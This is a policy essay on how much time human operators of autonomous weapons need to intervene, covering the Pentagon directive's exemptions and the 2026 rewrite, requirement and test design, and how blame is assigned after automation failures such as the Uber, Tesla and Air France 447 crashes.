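The Pentagon could set required response times without changing the directive, which makes its research and engineering chief responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons, and for concrete, testable requirements for every part that isn't AI. Either could include an operator's response time. The directive also applies MIL-STD-882E, a safety standard that grades software partly by whether a safeguard would have time to take effect if the software went wrong.

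### The exemption for fast defenses

Most autonomous weapons must pass the senior review twice. At the second review, before fielding, officials must verify that the interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. They could ask for measured response times.

Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from this review if they defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles by intercepting time-critical attacks or attacks by many weapons at once. To qualify, they must target only equipment, not people. Phalanx fits this description, as does Patriot when it defends a base against missiles. A separate clause exempts similar defenses for uncrewed vehicles.

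There are good reasons for the exemption. Ships and bases need these defenses, armed forces have used them for decades, and people have too little time to approve each shot. The exemption also covers only the senior review, so the weapons still have to meet the rules on interfaces, testing and training. The department must document that the exemption applies before development and again before fielding.

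Even so, the weapons whose operators have the least time are exempt from review by the senior officials. The exemption is for attacks too fast for ordinary decisions, but a weapon qualifies only if its operator can intervene before too much damage occurs. Against the fastest sea-skimming missile in the earlier calculation, an operator has about nine seconds at best. A program claiming the exemption could reasonably be required to show how many of its operators can stop a mistaken engagement in the time they have. If few can, the weapon isn't operator-supervised in practice, and its safety depends on the limits the crew sets beforehand.

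### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and, as CSIS points out, put it on a fixed revision schedule for the first time. The memorandum aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers", but it also requires AI systems to be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This definition has the same gap as the directive, since corrective action is useless if it comes too late.

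A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also worried that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would restrict US bases or flights. He asked six questions, including how the new edition would prevent attacks on US troops, and requested answers by June 26.

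According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Gallego had still received no reply about a week after the letter. A defense official told the outlet that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive's text does not support this, since it expressly allows weapons that select and engage targets without further human input and requires only that people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force.

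Others were less worried about the rewrite. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 edition, told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role into law. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said that any policy on this technology may be out of date in six months. That is a fair objection to detailed rules about software, but a much weaker one to rules about operators, whose reaction times won't change much that quickly.

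Proposals for the new text have focused on definitions. CSIS wants the directive to treat software that chooses targets as a weapon in its own right, even if it runs in a command center. Tan gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that scouts found 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. A new edition could settle that, but neither proposal would specify how long an operator should have to respond.

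The September deadline passed, and no new edition seems to have appeared by early December. Under the notification law, Congress should hear of any new edition within 30 days. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the Pentagon must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and must notify Congress within 30 days if it waives the senior review for an urgent military need.

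### Should the law set a minimum time?

Congress may go further. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the annual defense bill that a Senate committee finished on June 10. The draft would make the directive's review process law and require weapons to have a way for operators to stop them, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and adequate monitoring data for the people in charge. The published descriptions of the draft include no response time. According to NOTUS, the draft also does not specify what counts as appropriate human judgment.

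*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and time-critical defenses would be exempt. The group argues that an operator with less than a few seconds will approve engagements without really judging them, and that a legal minimum would make full autonomy an exception that someone has to justify.

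A fixed minimum is easy to check, because testers can measure the delay without involving operators. But five seconds is very little time. On the illustrative curve for drivers, 9 percent have not touched the controls by then, and a weapon operator has to identify a contact as well as react. Five seconds might let an operator cancel an attack they already had doubts about, but it would not be enough to discover from scratch that the target was wrong. A five-second minimum also risks becoming the standard design target, much as seven seconds became the usual warning time in driving experiments.

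The exemption covers the defenses where time is shortest, so the rule would mainly affect attacks whose timing the attacker can choose. In many of those, a much longer minimum would have little downside. A better law might require each program to measure how long its operators need and to give them at least that long, and never less than five seconds.

### Improving a requirement step by step

A requirement is useful only if a bad design would fail it. The table starts with a vague requirement and adds one condition at a time, using the ship's weapon from the timeline analysis as its example.

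| Requirement | What could still pass |
|---|---|
| The operator shall be able to intervene | Any weapon with a stop button |
| ...within 25 seconds of an alert | A weapon that one engineer once stopped in 24 seconds |
| ...in at least 95 percent of cases, with trained operators | Operators who stop every engagement, including those against real missiles |
| ...by correctly stopping or allowing the engagement | Fresh operators who are waiting for the alert |
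| ...four hours into a watch with no earlier alert | A weapon that fires at an airliner because its operator did not respond |
| ...and if the operator does not respond, the weapon shall hold fire | A weapon that the crew cannot use against the fastest missiles |

The Patriot batteries of 2003 would have passed the first version, since their crews could abort a missile in flight.

The word "correctly" makes the test much harder to design. Testers must decide beforehand what the right answer is, and the operator must be able to find the evidence for it within 25 seconds. If the display repeats the computer's mistake and the operator has no other source of information, the operator can only guess. One reason to count both kinds of error is that the directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, and explicitly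 rules out achieving safety by never firing.

Joel Warm recommended no more than four hours of continuous monitoring, but if crews stand six-hour watches, the test should last six hours. The requirement could also specify faults to include in the test, such as an IFF system that has been failing since before the watch began, as on the Gettysburg.

The last condition makes the weapon safer for friendly aircraft and more dangerous for the ship. For doubtful contacts, it turns an on-the-loop weapon into an in-the-loop one, because nothing happens until a person approves. That is reasonable for a contact that might be an airliner and has 30 seconds to go. For a very fast, low missile in a sector closed to aircraft, the captain may prefer the weapon to fire if nobody answers. The requirement should therefore let the captain choose the default for each sector before the watch, and make the display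 show which one applies. A complete version might read:

> When the weapon cannot identify a contact with confidence, it shall alert the operator at least 30 seconds before launch. Four hours into a watch with no earlier alert, trained operators shall correctly stop or allow the engagement within 25 seconds of the alert in at least 95 percent of cases. They shall meet this rate separately for contacts the weapon should engage and contacts it should not. If the operator does not respond within 25 seconds, the weapon shall hold fire and alert the watch officer, unless the captain has authorized automatic fire in that sector. Testers shall demonstrate these figures with 90 percent confidence.

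The default protects against operators who don't answer, but not against those who answer wrongly. It also applies only when the weapon flags uncertainty. A false track like Patriot's in 2003 would not set off an alert, so a program would need a second requirement for that case, with the time measured from the first sign of trouble on any of the crew's displays.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose that operators make the right decision in exactly 95 percent of cases. They could still get through ten trials without a mistake, and would do so about 60 percent of the time. To show that the true rate is higher, testers need a run of successes so long that operators with a 95 percent success rate would be unlikely to produce it. With no failures allowed, the number of trials n for a success rate R and a confidence C is:

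n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95 percent success at 90 percent confidence, this gives 44.9, so testers need 45 trials. For 99 percent success they need 230. If they allow some failures, they need more trials to reach the same confidence:

| Success rate to be shown | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 38 | 52 |
| 95% | 45 | 77 | 105 |
| 99% | 230 | 388 | 531 |

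A good system is most likely to fail the shortest test. If operators' true success rate is 98 percent, which is better than the requirement, they have only a 40 percent chance of getting through 45 trials without a failure. They would have about a 65 percent chance of passing a test with 105 trials and two failures allowed. A program manager who expects a good result therefore has a reason to pay for the longer test.

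The trials also have to be independent. Fifteen operators doing three trials each produce 45 results, but an operator who misreads the display once is likely to misread it again. If each operator's results have a correlation of 0.5, the 45 trials are equivalent to only about 23 independent ones. A perfect score would then show a success rate of about 90 percent, not 95.

Each operator can effectively be tested only once, because after the first alert they will expect another. The sample requirement needs 45 trials with contacts that the weapon should engage and 45 with contacts that it should not, so it requires 90 operators and 360 hours on watch. If the Navy wanted a 99 percent success rate for contacts that must not be shot at, it would need 275 operators and 1,100 hours. The four-hour experiment with four drones had 30 participants. Even if all 30 had responded perfectly to a single alert,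 that would have been enough to demonstrate a success rate of only about 93 percent.

Programs can reduce the burden by testing the machine separately from the operator. Software can check thousands of times overnight that the alert sounds on time and that the stop command works, and the directive calls for automated tools wherever feasible. Only the operator's part then has to be tested in the expensive trials. Testers can also record each response time instead of only whether it was under 25 seconds. If the times follow a known curve, about 20 might be enough to estimate the 95th percentile, but the estimate then depends on the curve's shape among the slowest operators, where there is the least data. Response times also don't show whether the operators' decisions were correct.

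The directive also requires appropriate testing of changes made after the first operational tests, and a new alert or display could change how operators respond. Repeating all 90 trials after every update would be impractical, so a program might repeat them only when an update changes what operators see or how much time they have to respond. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's operational testing office ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

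### Why crews do better in tests than in the field

Operators in a test know that something is going to happen, so they watch more closely and keep their hands near the controls. They have often rehearsed the response as well. Drivers took over about one second faster on their second try than on their first, and airline pilots handled a stall worse when they had not been told to expect one. A one-second difference matters little when operators have 25 seconds to respond. It is a much bigger concern if a crew does not recognize the problem at all, as happened in the later Patriot tests that departed from the script.

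Testers also need far more problems per hour than a crew would meet in service, and this changes how operators judge doubtful evidence. Suppose the operator from the earlier calculation, with a sensitivity of 2.7, tries to make as few errors as possible. If the weapon should not engage half of the contacts in a test, the operator will catch 91 percent of those contacts. If only one contact in a thousand is like that in service, the same operator will catch 11 percent. Few real operators would follow the odds so strictly, particularly when a mistake could kill hundreds of people. But a weapon could still pass its test comfortably and fail the requirement at sea with the same equipment and crew.

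The best remedy is to hide the test inside ordinary work. Airport security services insert images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, so screeners never know when they are being tested. A navy could likewise insert false contacts into a routine watch, provided that the launchers physically could not fire. Setting them to standby would not be enough, as the second Patriot shooting showed. Another vessel would have to defend the ship during the test, and the scenarios would have to keep changing because crews would soon talk about them.

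Where hidden tests are impossible, testers can give each operator a single alert at an unpredictable time and say that the study is about something else, such as fatigue. They can also choose ordinary crews instead of the best ones, and have them work with the weapon's usual rate of false alarms for a few weeks before the test.

Field records could then show how far off the tests were. The directive already provides for collecting data after the first operational tests, and a weapon could log every alert and response at almost no cost. The Senate draft would add a central repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The near misses would be the most valuable records, because they would include cases where crews noticed a mistake and stopped the weapon in time.

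## Who is blamed when a handover fails?

A weapon that logs every alert and response would also provide evidence for deciding who was at fault after an accident. Early accounts often blame the person at the controls, even if designers and managers left them little chance of succeeding. In recent cases, courts have shifted some of the blame to companies, but only years after the crash. Armed forces have been less consistent. The US Navy decorated one captain whose ship shot down the wrong aircraft and removed another whose ship did the same.

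### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure of a system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that operators can absorb blame in a similar way, but that this protects the technology at the operators' expense.

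Her first premise is that many people and machines share control of an automated system. Designers choose what the operator sees, managers decide how many people are on duty and what gets repaired, and regulators decide which shortcuts to tolerate. Software does much of the moment-to-moment work.

Her second premise is that responsibility stays with the nearest person anyway. US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, even if the autopilot flies most of the route. People who say "human error" usually mean the operator's error, although designers' mistakes are human error too.

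Elish concludes that blaming the operator protects the system's reputation, and illustrates this with autopilot certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot still counts as having worked, so only the pilot appears to be at fault.

Her oldest case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. No instrument showed the water level directly, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Yet within two weeks, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission later described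 problems throughout the plant but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

Elish's other main case is Air France 447. American news reports in 2012 concentrated on the pilots' confusion. She points out that CNN waited until the second half of its story to mention that Airbus had known about icing in the speed probes and had begun to replace them.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer. By the time the public learned of the overdoses, almost two years after the first, investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer. The only sign of a fault the technicians had seen was that patients reported pain. Elish infers that crumple zones form most easily right after a highly publicized accident, and when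 the machine did what its designers intended.

### What would count against the claim?

Elish calls the crumple zone concept a provocation, and she limits it to public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States. Her few cases can't show how common crumple zones are. The idea is also hard to disprove if every blamed operator counts as confirmation and every blamed manufacturer as an exception.

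A fair test of Elish's argument has to compare the operator's share of the blame with the control they had. A case supports her if an ordinary, attentive operator would have lacked the time or information to prevent the accident, but the actual operator took most of the blame. It counts against her if an ordinary operator could easily have prevented the accident, or if the authorities mainly blamed the people who designed and ran the system. If the system's reputation suffers as much as the operator's, blaming the operator has not protected the system.

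### The Uber safety driver

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

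According to the full NTSB report, the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier positions. It detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and to leave hard braking to the driver if braking could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

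Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Safety drivers in the California road tests responded faster than that on average, though Vasquez never got a takeover request. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages on a different phone.

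Uber had a good deal of control too. About five months before the crash, it had replaced its two-person crews with single drivers, which let it run more cars. Its cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Researchers have extensively studied how well people monitor automation for failures, and the NTSB concluded that "humans are very poor at this task". It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

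The criminal case was more one-sided. In a March letter, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Her lawyer argued that with only one person in the car, a crash was a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's only job was to watch the road.

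This supports Elish's second premise better than her conclusion. Only Vasquez was convicted, but Uber's technology lost its reputation. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* notes that the company settled with Herzberg's family. Uber also stopped testing in Arizona, and when it resumed elsewhere, it put two people in each car and left Volvo's automatic braking on. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, its revised software began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. A better design could therefore have saved Herzberg even with a distracted driver.

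### Tesla's share of the fault

In April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 100 km/h while reaching for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a jury assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Tesla owes $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla asked the judge to set the verdict aside, but she refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

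Tesla then appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business group that supports Tesla, argues that the law should not oblige carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also wants the appeals court to throw out the judgment, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Failing that, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would reduce the total to about $170 million:

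42.6 + 3 × 42.6 ≈ 170

The jurors assigned most of the fault to the driver, which seems reasonable because he stopped watching the road in a car that required him to watch it. They could divide the fault, so they didn't have to blame only him or only the machine.

### Air France 447 in court

French prosecutors could not charge the pilots of flight 447, who died in the crash, so the criminal case was against Airbus and Air France. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, but it later went to trial. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies. The court found that they had made careless errors but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

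This reasoning shows how the law can unintentionally leave the blame with an operator, who acts last. A manufacturer's error may have made a bad takeover much more likely, but it is hard to prove beyond dispute that a different crew would also have failed to recover, especially when 13 other crews kept control.

On May 21, 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. Prosecutors had focused on poor training and the failure to follow up earlier incidents (Reuters, *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*, 2026). Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, less than €1,000 for each person killed. The French pilots' union SNPL welcomed the ruling in its statement *Crash du vol AF447* (2026). Airbus (2026) said it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, so the conviction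 may not be final.

The court held Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. A moral crumple zone would produce the opposite result, and this crash is one of the two main cases from which Elish developed the idea. The court's phrase would overstate the companies' role if read as an account of causes, because the BEA found that the climb came mainly from the pilot's inputs. The ruling came 17 years after the crash and 14 years after the headlines about the pilots, so it is compatible with Elish's view that crumple zones form in the immediate aftermath, though it suggests that they need not last.

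In a second French case, a Paris court on September 28, 2026 gave the Spanish airline Swiftair the same maximum fine for involuntary manslaughter over the 2014 crash of a plane it had chartered to Air Algérie, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026).

### Discipline after the military shootings

The Navy disciplined nobody on the Vincennes for shooting down Iran Air flight 655. The captain later received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, for his time in command. Admiral Crowe defended both the captain's decision and the Aegis system. The investigators said Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly near the fighting. Officials placed little blame on either the operators or the equipment, so the outcome doesn't fit Elish's pattern.

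The second Patriot shooting of 2003 fits it much better. The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, whose order to ready the launchers had unintentionally let the computer fire. The officer had a little control, since he or she could have checked the mode. But Hawley traced the shooting to much earlier decisions, which a reprimand for one officer could not correct. The Army also changed the equipment, so it was not treating the technology as faultless.

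After the Gettysburg shooting, the Navy removed the captain from command. He had far more authority than a Patriot officer, and the investigators found his decision wrong given everything he could have known. But he had not caused the faults in the IFF system or decided that his ship would rarely sail with the carrier group. The Navy also paid to correct faults in Aegis, which suggests it did not want him to take all the blame.

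The severity of the discipline does not match the harm done. The Vincennes killed 290 people, while the Gettysburg's missiles killed nobody. The cases are too few, and those two are more than three decades apart, so we cannot tell whether the difference in discipline comes from the evidence, the victims' nationality or a change in the Navy's standards.

### Do operators deserve the blame?

Some operators were negligent, and calling them crumple zones can hide that. A safety driver who streams a television show is disobeying her employer. Elish can reply that the employer contributed by giving one person a job that people are known to do badly and then not checking on her. That is a good reason to blame Uber as well, but it does not clear Vasquez, because she chose to start a video, which is easier to avoid than letting attention drift during a dull watch.

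Whether it is fair to blame an operator depends partly on what a careful person could have done in the same seat. A careful person would probably have seen Herzberg in time. The crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, had been trained to trust the computer, and received no alert that anything was wrong. Blaming them would be much less fair, even though in both cases a person failed to stop a machine.

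Military commanders raise a different difficulty for Elish's argument, because they accept responsibility as part of the job. A captain answers for everything the ship does, including mistakes by people the captain has never supervised directly. Officers know this when they take command, which gives them a strong reason to find faults before a fight. A captain also has powers that a hired safety driver lacks, such as ordering more drills or telling superiors that the ship is not ready.

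But this defense works only as far as those powers extend. A captain can't redesign a display or lengthen a training course ashore. If responsibility by office stops at the ship, the people who could make those changes have less reason to act. The defense is weaker still for the Patriot tactical director, who was running a watch, not commanding the battalion.

Recent verdicts against manufacturers are the best evidence that blame does not always stay with the operator, but they have limits. Reuters notes that the French fines amount to a few minutes of either company's revenue. The Tesla award is large enough to influence a design, but most of it is punitive damages, which an appeals court might cut. Both rulings also came at least six years after the crash, too late to protect an operator from the first accusations.

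Weapon makers are much harder to sue than makers of cars or airliners. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by relatives of passengers on Iran Air 655 against the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis. Suits arising from combat face special legal barriers, so the outcomes of the Tesla and Airbus cases are weak evidence of what would happen after a military handover.

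### A law that ties blame to time

Courts usually decide after a crash how much could have been expected of the driver, but Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* settles part of that question in advance for cars that the government has authorized to drive themselves. In the Act, the "user-in-charge" is the person who could take over, a "transition demand" is a takeover request (as in UN Regulation 157), and the "transition period" is the time budget that follows the request.

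Under the Act, ministers must set requirements that make the period long enough for the user to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely and legally during the period, alert the user again when it ends, and deal safely with the situation if the user has not taken over. The Act does not specify the period in seconds or the share of users for whom it must be long enough.

A separate part of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), gives the user-in-charge immunity from prosecution for how the car drives. The immunity does not cover the user's own condition, such as being drunk. It ends when the transition period does, unless the car then breaks its duty to deal safely with a user who hasn't responded. With a transition period of ten seconds, for example, it would work like this:

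| What happens | Could the user be convicted over the driving? |
|---|---|
| The car hits a cyclist without having issued a demand | No |
| The car swerves into another lane six seconds after the demand | No |
| The user takes over after two seconds and carelessly hits a car alongside | Yes |
| The user takes over after two seconds, drives carefully, and crashes because of what the car did earlier | No |
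| The user does not respond, and the car crashes because it fails to deal safely with that | No |
| The user does not respond, and commits an offense after ten seconds although the car did all it had to | Yes |

In the first row, the company bears the risk of a silent failure, which is the reverse of what happened to Vasquez. But the Act would not have protected her or McGee, because it covers people who are allowed to stop watching the road, and both were supposed to keep watching.

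The third row shows a weakness that the Act shares with UN Regulation 157. A user who takes over too hastily is no longer the user-in-charge, so they lose the immunity for what they do next. The Act softens this a little where the car helped cause the crash, because it compares the user with a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". A court could count having just looked up from a film as one of those circumstances.

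A user who claims immunity must prove that the car was driving itself and that the transition period had not ended after a valid demand to take over. If the user instead produces enough evidence that the car failed to deal safely with the situation when the user did not respond to the demand, prosecutors must disprove this beyond reasonable doubt. In either case, the verdict could depend on the car's log of when it issued the demand.

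The immunity did not take effect when the Act passed, and ministers have to bring it into force by regulation. It also covers only criminal liability, so victims can still seek compensation.

### Could armed forces adopt a similar rule?

A military version would not need a change in criminal law, since a reprimand and the loss of a command are administrative measures. A service could promise not to discipline operators for failing to stop a mistaken engagement unless the weapon had alerted them and then given them as much time as tests had shown they needed. Under the sample requirement for a ship's weapon, that time would be 25 seconds.

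This rule would have protected the crew that shot down the Tornado. It would also have protected the tactical director in the second shooting from discipline for not aborting the missile, but perhaps not for ordering the launchers to be readied. That order was a deliberate act, like a driver's decision to grab the wheel. Whether it was careless would depend on how clearly the display showed the mode.

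The British rule relies on the car being able to stop if nobody responds. A weapon has no such safe default, so the captain would have to answer for whichever default was chosen before the watch. Against the fastest missiles, the watch crew should not be held responsible for failing to stop the shot; that responsibility would lie with whoever authorized automatic fire in that sector.

Someone would also have to answer for the time limit itself. In Britain, the company behind an authorized car is accountable to the regulator for how it drives. The closest equivalent at the Pentagon would be the official who accepts the test results and signs a statement that operators have enough time. Without that signature, the immunity could leave nobody accountable for a death, because the people who made the important decisions may have changed jobs years before. The senior review under Directive 3000.09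 would be a natural point to require the signature, but the fast defensive weapons that need it most are exempt.

No such promise could cover war crimes, which governments have a duty to prosecute. But an honest mistake about a target is not usually a war crime, so the promise would still cover cases like the ones above. It might also make crews more willing to report near misses, because an operator who stopped a mistaken shot with a second to spare would have less to fear from explaining the delay.
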